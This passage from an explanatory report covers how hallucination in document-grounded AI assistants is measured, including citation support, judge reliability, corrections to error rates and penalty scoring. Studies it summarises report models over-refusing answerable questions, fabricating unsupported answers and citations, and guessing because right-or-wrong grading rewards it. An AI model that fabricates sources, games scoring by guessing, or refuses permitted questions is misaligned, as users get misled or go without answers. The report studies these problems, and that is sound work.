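The rates come from tests the researchers ran between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because they cover earlier versions of the products. They do not cover Protégé and CoCounsel, which LLRX dates to January and August 2025. The study also drew complaints about its method and fairness, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The first version left out Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access, and they added it once the company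 agreed. The study's examples are now more useful than its rates, because they show which errors are missed by checking only that a cited source exists.

### HalluHard: citations over several turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and tested newer, general-purpose models on 500 of them. Another model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. For questions outside coding, a judge model searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could, and checked separately whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either check.

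In an example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time.

The table gives the share of claims that failed each check on the research questions:

| Model | Web search | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
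|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search made most references real, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support. Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from a link. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopedic sources, so GPT may have cited papers after seeing only a summary of them.

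Without web search, the models had no sources to consult, yet 61% to 72% of their claims came with a correct reference. A correct reference is therefore poor evidence that a model consulted the source while answering.

Across all four fields, web search lowered the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT. On legal questions, however, GPT's rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. Errors also became more common in later turns, except in coding. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, so testing an assistant on single questions may understate its error rate.

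These rates would probably be lower for a travel assistant, which has only a handbook to cite, because HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard and the models had to find their own sources. HalluHard's judge checks only claims that come with a citation, so it does not measure coverage.

### Strict, loose and no use of documents

A model can also have relevant passages in its context and still answer from memory. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, studied this with 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 general ones from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. They broke the questions into smaller ones and had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B answer each in three ways:

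- *Strict use*: answer only from the retrieved passages, or give no answer.
- *Loose use*: combine the passages with the model's own knowledge.
- *No documents*: answer from memory.

Elchafei and colleagues labelled the evidence "overridden" when the retriever had found relevant passages and one of the other two methods succeeded where strict use failed. This happened for 28.4% of the smaller medical questions and 42.3% of the general ones. Retrieval found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively. They conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence, not whether the retriever finds it.

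One of the study's own examples weakens that conclusion. The question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The retrieved passages were closely related but gave little or no support for the answer, Billy Vessels. Under strict use, the model declined to answer, which was probably right. Under loose use, it supplied the name from memory. The study counts this as overridden evidence, although the passages were insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

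The rates for individual models point to the same problem. All three models used the same retriever and the same smaller set of medical questions, yet the share labelled as retrieval failures was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. So the labels must depend partly on how the models answered. The 28.4% and 42.3% figures probably overstate how often a model failed to use evidence that would have settled the question.

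Loose use also gave better final answers than strict use. On complex medical questions, Gemini's F1 was 0.176 under strict use, 0.357 under loose use and 0.340 with no documents. But a justified refusal gets no credit under F1. A model may also be able to answer these medical questions from memory, whereas on questions about a company's own rules, loose use would mostly add guesses.

The study still shows that an answer can come from memory even when closely related passages accompany it. If the assistant must also cite a source, it may well choose one of those passages, and a reader who only glances at the passage could think it supports the answer.

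### Whether the user needs to know that the model used the source

An employee who opens the handbook and reads sentence 2 only needs it to support the claim. The sentence establishes the deadline whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. People also write from memory and look up the reference later, and readers don't usually object if the reference is right. Support also has a practical advantage, since anyone with the document can check it.

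Wallat and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a cited source to support the claim in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and even checking a citation takes expertise. A model that looks for supporting text after generating its answer may also miss contrary evidence. Suppose the search returns this year's handbook, which gives a 17-day deadline, and last year's, which gives 30 days. A model that has learned 30 days as the usual rule could cite last year's handbook, which does support the claim. The employee would find the sentence, trust it and file too late.

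Whether the assistant used the cited source also matters to whoever maintains it. If the assistant gets the deadline right only because the company's rule is a common one, it may keep giving the old answer after the company changes the rule. Tests on the current handbook would not reveal this, because every citation would pass.

For most users, an evaluator should score the answers for existence, support and coverage, and check that no newer or more authoritative document contradicts the cited one. Whether the system used the cited document is better tested before release, by changing rules in copies of the documents and checking that both the answers and the citations reflect the changes.

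## Judges: how people and models apply the definition

RIKER's questions call for short answers in a fixed format, so a program can compare them with stored answers and no judge is needed. For answers in ordinary sentences, evaluators use human annotators, entailment models, or language models with a grading prompt. These judges have to decide, for example, whether "up to 180 francs" in the handbook supports "You can claim 180 francs a night". No definition covers every case, and two judges with the same definition can measure different facets if they settle the remaining cases differently.

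### How the three kinds of judge work

Human annotators follow written instructions. TRIVIA+ is a collection of labelled answers for testing automatic judges, described in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supported and supplementary sentences count as faithful. If the travel assistant adds "Remember to keep your receipt", one annotator might label it "supplementary" and another "not mentioned". Only the second label would fail the answer.

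Entailment models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To check an answer, an evaluator gives the model the handbook as the first text and the answer as the second. The model returns the probability that the handbook entails the answer, and the evaluator fails the answer if that probability is below a threshold, often 0.5.

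The sentence "Geneva is in the French-speaking part of Switzerland" is neutral with respect to the handbook. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025), another collection for testing judges, counts both neutral and contradicted texts as hallucinated, so it measures faithfulness. An evaluator who used the same examples and model but counted only contradicted texts would measure contradiction instead.

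A language model acting as a judge receives the documents, the answer, usually the question, and a prompt that defines a failure, then returns a verdict. The evaluator can change the definition by editing a sentence of the prompt, but the model may apply it more strictly or more loosely than the evaluator intended. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared judge models with a human annotator on 102 claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied their "overstated" label to borderline claims that the annotator let pass. A judge like that would probably flag "You can claim 180 francs a night".

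### Two grading prompts for the same answers

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the definition in the prompt matters. They had three small models each answer the same 300 questions from three quiz collections, and one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. An answer failed if it contradicted the quiz's reference answer or contained a specific false detail. The annotator could look things up when the reference wasn't enough to decide. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, the capital of France" passes and "Paris, founded in 1887" fails. "I am not sure" also passes, because it makes no false claim.

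Seven AI judges labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and barred judges from using outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details, and stressed that a claim is not contradicted just because the reference omits it.

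Valjakka and colleagues compared the judges with the human annotator using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall failure rate but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

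Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for GPT-5.4's verdicts on the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 failed all 153 answers that the annotator had failed, but also 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. It agreed with the annotator on 156 answers, or 52%. A judge that failed 99% of answers at random would have agreed on about 51%, so kappa is only 0.02. Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 136 of the answers that the annotator had failed and 40 of those the annotator had passed. Agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.62.

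The table gives each judge's kappa on Mistral-7B's answers:

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.22 |

A second person independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271 of them, a kappa of 0.81. The highest kappa for an AI judge in this test was 0.78, on Llama-3-8B's answers, although GPT-5-mini reached 0.81 on the same answers in a later run.

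The factual-correctness prompt raised kappa in 19 of the 21 pairings of a judge with one of the three answering models. Llama-3-8B was the judge in both exceptions. With that prompt, it passed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 bad answers, although it had judged six simple practice cases correctly. Success on a few easy examples therefore doesn't show that a judge will be accurate on real answers.

### Why the verdicts changed

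The factual-correctness prompt was also longer, with numbered rules and a decision tree, so the extra guidance might have explained the improvement. To find out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a detailed version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. They then had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers under each of the four. Its kappa with the human annotator was:

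| Definition | Short prompt | Prompt with rules and decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the definition raised kappa by at least 0.3 in both columns. Adding rules and a decision tree barely changed kappa for the factual-correctness prompt and lowered it for the faithfulness prompt.

A second experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both people had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol then deleted everything except the core answer, without adding or changing a word. For a question about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, this meant keeping the title and deleting the publication date and plot. People checked the cuts and rejected two, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16.

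Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini failed 73 of the full answers (53%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23%). After shortening, 45 answers changed from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. Additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms. The remaining 32 may be due to wording that differed from the reference or additions that survived the cuts.

An entailment model had the same problem in a more extreme form. With the reference as the first text and a threshold of 0.5, it failed 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had passed. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 helped, but kappa was still only 0.22 to 0.40. The threshold controls how much evidence an answer needs, and no setting lets the model separate true additions from false ones.

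The judges also did worse on long answers. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Document-grounded answers are often at least that long.

### What the two prompts mean for document-grounded answers

Valjakka and colleagues limit their conclusion to quizzes with short reference answers. A reference such as "Joshua" supports almost nothing except the name, so nearly any full sentence goes beyond it. A handbook or a set of retrieved passages supports much more, so a faithfulness prompt should cause fewer disagreements with those references.

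The low kappa also doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is a bad judge of faithfulness. It failed answers with true additions, as its prompt required, and the study counted these verdicts as errors because the human labels measured factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with those labels under either prompt, so it probably let many true additions pass even when the prompt ruled them out. That would suit a quiz, but in a test of the travel assistant it would hide unsupported additions, such as general hotel advice that isn't in the handbook. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness, so the study can't show which of the two judges measures it better.

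Before using a judge, an evaluator can run a small test to find out which facet of hallucination its scores measure. The evaluator adds one true but unsupported sentence to each of fifty faithful answers, then counts how often the judge marks the additions as hallucinations.

### How well judges match people on documents

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges for the current version of FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had already rated. The human raters had found 252 of them grounded in the document and 68 ungrounded. Because the groups are so unequal, plain accuracy is misleading, and a judge that passed every response would be right 78.8% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by macro-F1. F1 for one group of responses is:

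F1 = 2c / (j + h)

Here j is the number of responses that the judge puts in the group, h is the number that the human raters put there, and c is the number that both put there. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, so the 68 ungrounded responses count as much as the 252 grounded ones. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses failed (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
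|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.9 |
| Passing every response | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any judge tested but missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. The two judges that Cheng and colleagues chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, caught more but raised many more false alarms. People had passed more than half of the responses that each of these two judges failed. The task is hard because one unsupported claim in a long response about a long document is enough to fail the response, but an individual verdict from either judge is still weak evidence of whether that response is grounded.

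FaithJudge, which uses human labels for other responses to the same source, did better on shorter texts. Tamber and colleagues tested it on the FaithBench summaries, leaving out the borderline ones. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%), for a balanced accuracy of 84.0% and a macro-F1 of 82.1. The best balanced accuracy without the human labels was 68.8%.

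The labels helped less on question-answering responses from RAGTruth, where balanced accuracy was 85.4% for FaithJudge and 81.6% for the same model with a prompt from FACTS Grounding. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench also fell to 77.6% when the borderline summaries were included and counted as hallucinated. Because the method relies on people having labelled other responses to the same source, it suits a fixed leaderboard, where one set of labels can be used to evaluate many models, but not a live assistant that receives new questions.

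The choice of model as judge can change a hallucination rate several times over. Tamber and colleagues had three models use the FaithJudge method on 511 responses from each of the three. The table gives the number of responses that each judge counted as hallucinated:

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
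| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The same responses from o3-mini have a hallucination rate of 6%, 13% or 18%, depending on the judge. The rankings are more stable. All three judges rank Llama 4 Maverick last, and the other two models swap places only under Gemini, where they are two responses apart. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, and rates from different judges are not comparable.

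Some studies report closer agreement between models and people. *ragR* (2026) describes a software package that includes the Ragas scores, and found that the package's faithfulness verdicts matched those of human annotators on 90.1% to 93.1% of items. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, and GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of more than 0.77 with theirs. But correlation doesn't reflect a constant difference between scorers, and GPT-5.1's average score was 0.02 higher than one expert's and 0.06 higher than the other's. *Averaging Bias* (2026) checked model judges against an annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B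 disagreed on as many as 29%.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for FACTS Grounding. Judging one sentence is easier than judging a long response, and high raw agreement is easier to reach when nearly everything is faithful. For a company, the relevant figure is how often its own judge agrees with people on its own answers.

### What a collection for testing judges should contain

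Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, list seven properties that such a collection should have:

- The errors occurred naturally, so nobody planted them.
- People checked the labels used for testing.
- The documents are long.
- The labels used for training contain realistic mistakes.
- Both contradictions and unsupported additions appear.
- The answers come from several models.
- They cover several subject areas.

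None of the 23 existing collections they reviewed had all seven. Long retrieved documents and realistic mistakes in the training labels were the rarest.

Testing on natural errors matters because planted ones are too easy to spot. One detection method reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had written the hallucinations on request. The same method reached only 66% to 69% on natural errors from RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. A vendor that reports near-perfect detection may have used planted errors.

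The mix of texts in a benchmark can also change which judge looks best. Emery and colleagues, who work for Quotient AI, found that their company's detector had the highest overall accuracy of the seven tested on *HalluMix*, at 82%. But on summaries of medical papers, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 91% for Patronus Lynx. Quotient's detector checks one sentence at a time, and Emery and colleagues think it raises false alarms on long texts because a sentence such as "It also reduced pain" is unclear without the one before. On one set of short texts, Quotient's detector was right 86% of the time and Lynx 69%.

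TRIVIA+ has 3,224 samples, with documents of up to 94,000 characters and as many as six annotations per sample. Annotators found hallucinations in 35% of the samples. Chen and colleagues chose questions on which a leading model's answer shared few words with the reference, so this is not an ordinary error rate. In their tests, a plain LLM judge was competitive with detectors trained for the job. Faulty training labels hurt detectors most when the mistakes depended on the sample. For instance, a detector can learn to fail every true addition if its training labels come from a judge that does so.

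### How judge errors change a hallucination rate

Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low hallucination rate. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, which is close to FaithJudge's performance on the clear FaithBench cases. Let θ be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The share that it flags altogether is:

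p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

With a true rate of 5%, the judge flags 0.8 × 5% = 4% of all answers correctly and 0.1 × 95% = 9.5% by mistake, so the measured rate is 13.5%. Other true rates give these results:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 45% |

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful answers and misses 20% of hallucinated ones. A system that never hallucinates would then have a measured hallucination rate of 10%. A system with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate only about a quarter higher than a system with a true rate of 5%, even though it hallucinates twice as often. Above a true rate of one in three, missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms, so the measured rate is lower than the true rate.

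Solving the equation for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

For a measured rate of 13.5%, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. The evaluator has people label a sample of answers, compares the judge's verdicts with their labels to estimate s and f, and puts the estimates into the formula.

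### When the correction fails

The formula divides by s − f, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's J. If a judge flags good and bad answers equally often, J is zero and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires J to differ from zero. Dividing by a small J also magnifies every error in the measured rate. With J at 0.7, an error of one point in p becomes an error of 1.4 points in θ. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a J of about 0.32 in the FACTS validation, so the same error would become 3.1 points.

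Uncertainty about f can be just as damaging when hallucinations are rare. If the judge flags 20 of 200 answers that people labeled good, the estimate of f is 10%, plus or minus about four points. A measured rate of 13.5% then corrects to 10.1% if f is really 6%, and to −0.8% if f is 14%. The evaluator knows only that the true rate is between zero and about 10%.

The FACTS scores give another impossible result. Averaged over its two judges, the validation by Cheng and colleagues gives s = 58% and f = 22%. OpenAI's o3 failed on 63.8% of the requests, so the formula gives a true rate of 116%. Answers that don't address the request also count as failures in the published score, but the validation did not cover them. The validation set had only 68 ungrounded responses, too few to estimate s precisely. The judges may also treat o3's answers differently from those in the validation set.

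Differences of that kind are the most serious problem when an evaluator compares models. Valjakka and colleagues found that the rate of false alarms depends on which model wrote the answers. In the experiment with four prompts, GPT-5-mini wrongly failed 8% of Llama's good answers, 6% of Gemma's and 21% of Mistral's, even under the better of the two factual-correctness prompts. Estimating s and f once and using them for every model would save on expensive human labels, but it would ignore these differences.

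Suppose that two travel assistants both have a true rate of 5%, and that the judge catches 80% of bad answers from each. One is terse, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its good answers. The other adds friendly remarks that need no support, and the judge wrongly flags 20%. Applying the same correction to both, with f = 10%, makes the comparison worse:

| Assistant | True rate | Measured rate | After the shared correction |
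|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 5% | 8.8% | −1.8% |
| Friendly | 5% | 23.0% | 18.6% |

The false gap grows from 14 points to 20. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction reversed the result. Two models had answered biology exam questions, and the corrected scores put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where it was barely distinguishable from guessing. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, publishing the estimates with their margins of error, and distrusting a shared correction if the estimates differ.

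Another method, PPI++, was more reliable in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = h + λ(p − q)

The estimated share of bad answers is h + λ(p − q), where h is the share of bad answers in the sample that people labelled, q is the share of that sample that the judge flags, and p is the share of all answers that it flags. The weight λ depends on how useful the judge is. For a poor judge it is near zero, which leaves the human figure almost unchanged. If people find 6% of 200 answers bad, and the judge flags 14% of those 200 but 13.5% of all answers, a weight of 0.5 gives 6% + 0.5 × (13.5% − 14%) = 5.75%. The method needs a labelled sample from every model in the comparison, so it saves less labour than using one correction for all models appears to.

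Either method can only estimate the rate that the human annotators would have found. If the annotators accepted true additions, the corrected rate won't count them either, however strict the judge's prompt was. The annotators therefore need the same definition of the facet as the judge, including the same rules for borderline cases.

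## How the choice of facets changes scores and rankings

Even if a judge makes no mistakes, two evaluators can rank the same systems in opposite orders because they count different facets. Suppose that a company tests two travel assistants on 100 questions, 80 of which the handbook answers. The results are:

| Question and reply | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 76 | 66 |
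| Answerable, wrong answer | 4 | 2 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 12 |
| Unanswerable, fabricated answer | 16 | 2 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 4 | 18 |

An evaluator could turn these counts into any of the following scores:

| Score | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction accuracy | 95% | 82.5% | A |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 15% | A |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 76% | 66% | A |
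| Fabrication rate | 80% | 10% | B |
| Right answers, as a share of answers given | 79% | 94% | B |
| Right answers and correct refusals, as a share of all questions | 80% | 84% | B |

A's maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, and B's maker could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy on the questions B answers.

### How many questions have no answer

B leads in the last row only because a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the two success rates are:

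A = 0.95(1 − u) + 0.20u

B = 0.825(1 − u) + 0.90u

B leads when more than about 15% of the questions are unanswerable, because its 70-point advantage on those questions then outweighs A's 12.5-point advantage on the answerable ones. With 10% unanswerable questions, A would lead by 87.5% to 83.3%.

The share of unanswerable questions varies widely between published tests. Do Rosario and colleagues used 1.8% in a test of commercial products. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 10% in a test on Korean policy reports, and *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used 30% in a test on the video game Minecraft. A would beat B at 1.8% or 10% but lose at 30%.

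A company can estimate its own share of unanswerable questions from a sample of the questions its staff ask. It should still test with many more unanswerable questions than that share would give, because a handful is too few to measure fabrication. It can then put the measured rates into the formulas, with u set to the share estimated from the sample.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Thakur and colleagues asked about features that Minecraft's developers had added after the date of the documents, such as copper horse armour. Some models admitted that they lacked the information, and others said the item did not exist. Thakur and colleagues counted only the admissions as correct. When they also accepted the denials, their findings about retrieval held, but their findings about step-by-step reasoning and newer models changed.

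In the same experiments, letting a model search up to two more times raised average accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.3%. But in 30 of the 40 set-ups, the models became significantly worse at admitting that they lacked an answer. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed this decline.

Khoeurn and colleagues found a contrast similar to the one between A and B. A plain retrieval system refused the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. Their system, MARO, gave fuller answers but often hedged on unanswerable questions, for example by admitting that evidence was missing and then offering something related. They put hedges in a separate category because counting them as either refusals or answers would have hidden this behaviour.

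### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this grading encourages models to guess. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it declines, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong. They examined ten popular evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

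Supplying documents does not remove the incentive. As OpenAI points out, guessing still pays whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

Developers also use these scores to decide which changes to keep. To show the effect, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions, and the percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

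| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The change removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models.

This shows which behaviour the grading favours, but not how much of the hallucination in current models the grading explains. Developers care about more than accuracy. OpenAI, for example, rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task.

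### Penalties and the confidence threshold

An evaluator can remove the incentive to guess by deducting points for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong or fabricated answer costs k points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to earn:

p − k(1 − p)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + k) > k, so the model should answer only when:

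p > k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 4, an assistant should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. The table gives the threshold for several penalties, along with the total scores of the two travel assistants. With a penalty of k, A scores 76 − 20k and B scores 66 − 4k.

| Penalty k | Confidence threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76 | 66 |
| 0.625 | 38% | 63.5 | 63.5 |
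| 1 | 50% | 56 | 62 |
| 4 | 80% | −4 | 50 |
| 9 | 90% | −104 | 30 |

B leads once the penalty k exceeds 0.625, so even a mild penalty for errors favors it. This threshold also depends on the mix of questions. On the 80 answerable questions alone, A would score 76 − 4k and B 66 − 2k, so B would lead only if k were above 5.

*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems with retrieval, already used penalties. It deducts one point for a wrong answer and gives half a point for a useful answer with harmless minor errors.

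Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can adjust how readily it answers. The four models in their experiment declined more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they still gave so many wrong answers that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models largely ignore penalties stated in the prompt.

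Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* to separate the effects of the threshold and the wording. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A model that declines often after reading a scoring rule may therefore be reacting to the word "abstain" rather than to the stakes.

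Applying the penalty after collecting the answers makes more sense for a company choosing a product. Employees won't state a confidence threshold when they ask about hotels, so the company needs to know how the assistant behaves without one.

Penalty scoring gives every refusal zero, so it doesn't distinguish B's 12 unnecessary refusals from its 18 correct ones. A similar problem can arise in training. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that was not penalized for refusing answerable questions became very good at declining unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply. Evaluators who use penalties should still publish the over-refusal rate.

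### Three commercial products

In August 2026, do Rosario and colleagues used penalty scoring to compare three products that answer from uploaded documents. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, collected a web document for each, and uploaded all 1,000 documents to every product. For 18 of the questions, the collected document did not contain the answer. The researchers kept these as "canaries", questions that a system should decline. They asked every question three times, and three judge models from different companies graded the answers.

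| Product | Right, of all questions | Declined | Right when answering | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed far more in how often they answered questions that the documents did not cover. In the 54 trials that used these "canary" questions, Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI 12 and CustomGPT.ai 9.

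Each product comes first in a different column. Gemini gave the most right answers, OpenAI was right most often when it answered, and CustomGPT.ai answered the fewest canaries. CustomGPT.ai answered three canaries and OpenAI answered four, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and Gemini is too large to be easily explained by chance.

Thirty-three of Gemini's 53 canary answers were true. The scores published by do Rosario and colleagues count these 33 as errors because the documents did not support them. The next table compares those scores with a recalculation that counts true canary answers as right.

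| Penalty | True canary answers count as | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 1 | Right | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| 4 | Errors | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 4 | Right | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.777 |
| 9 | Errors | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |
| 9 | Right | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.665 |

When true canary answers count as errors, OpenAI leads at every penalty shown, and Gemini falls from second to last when the penalty reaches 9. When they count as correct, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1 and is second at 9. The order therefore depends on how the evaluator treats 33 of Gemini's 3,000 replies, although a large enough penalty puts OpenAI ahead of Gemini under either rule.

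Treating those answers as errors makes sense when testing whether a product keeps to its documents. A greater worry is that Gemini might answer just as readily when working from a company's private files, where its training could not supply the right answer. Although do Rosario and colleagues suggest this, they tested only public facts.

The study also used only 18 canaries, and asking each one three times added little information because the products behaved almost the same way in every round. The published margins of error are probably too narrow because they treat the 54 trials as independent. At a penalty of 4, the difference between OpenAI and Gemini narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance, and Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could not be distinguished.

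The prompts also differed: OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's did not, because the platform does not accept instructions with each request. The missing instruction probably hurt CustomGPT.ai on the canaries, yet it declined most often. Google's product ran on a Flash model, which is cheaper than its Pro models.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Deliberate bias is less likely because their product came last at a penalty of 4, their main setting, and they released the complete logs. But they chose what to measure, and they put much weight on the canary rate, on which their product came first.

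### One combined score or a profile

An evaluator that scores several facets can report each score separately or combine them. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024) introduced Trust-Score, which averages separate scores for correctness, refusals and citations. The LiveRAG competition used both correctness and faithfulness in its final score, according to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025).

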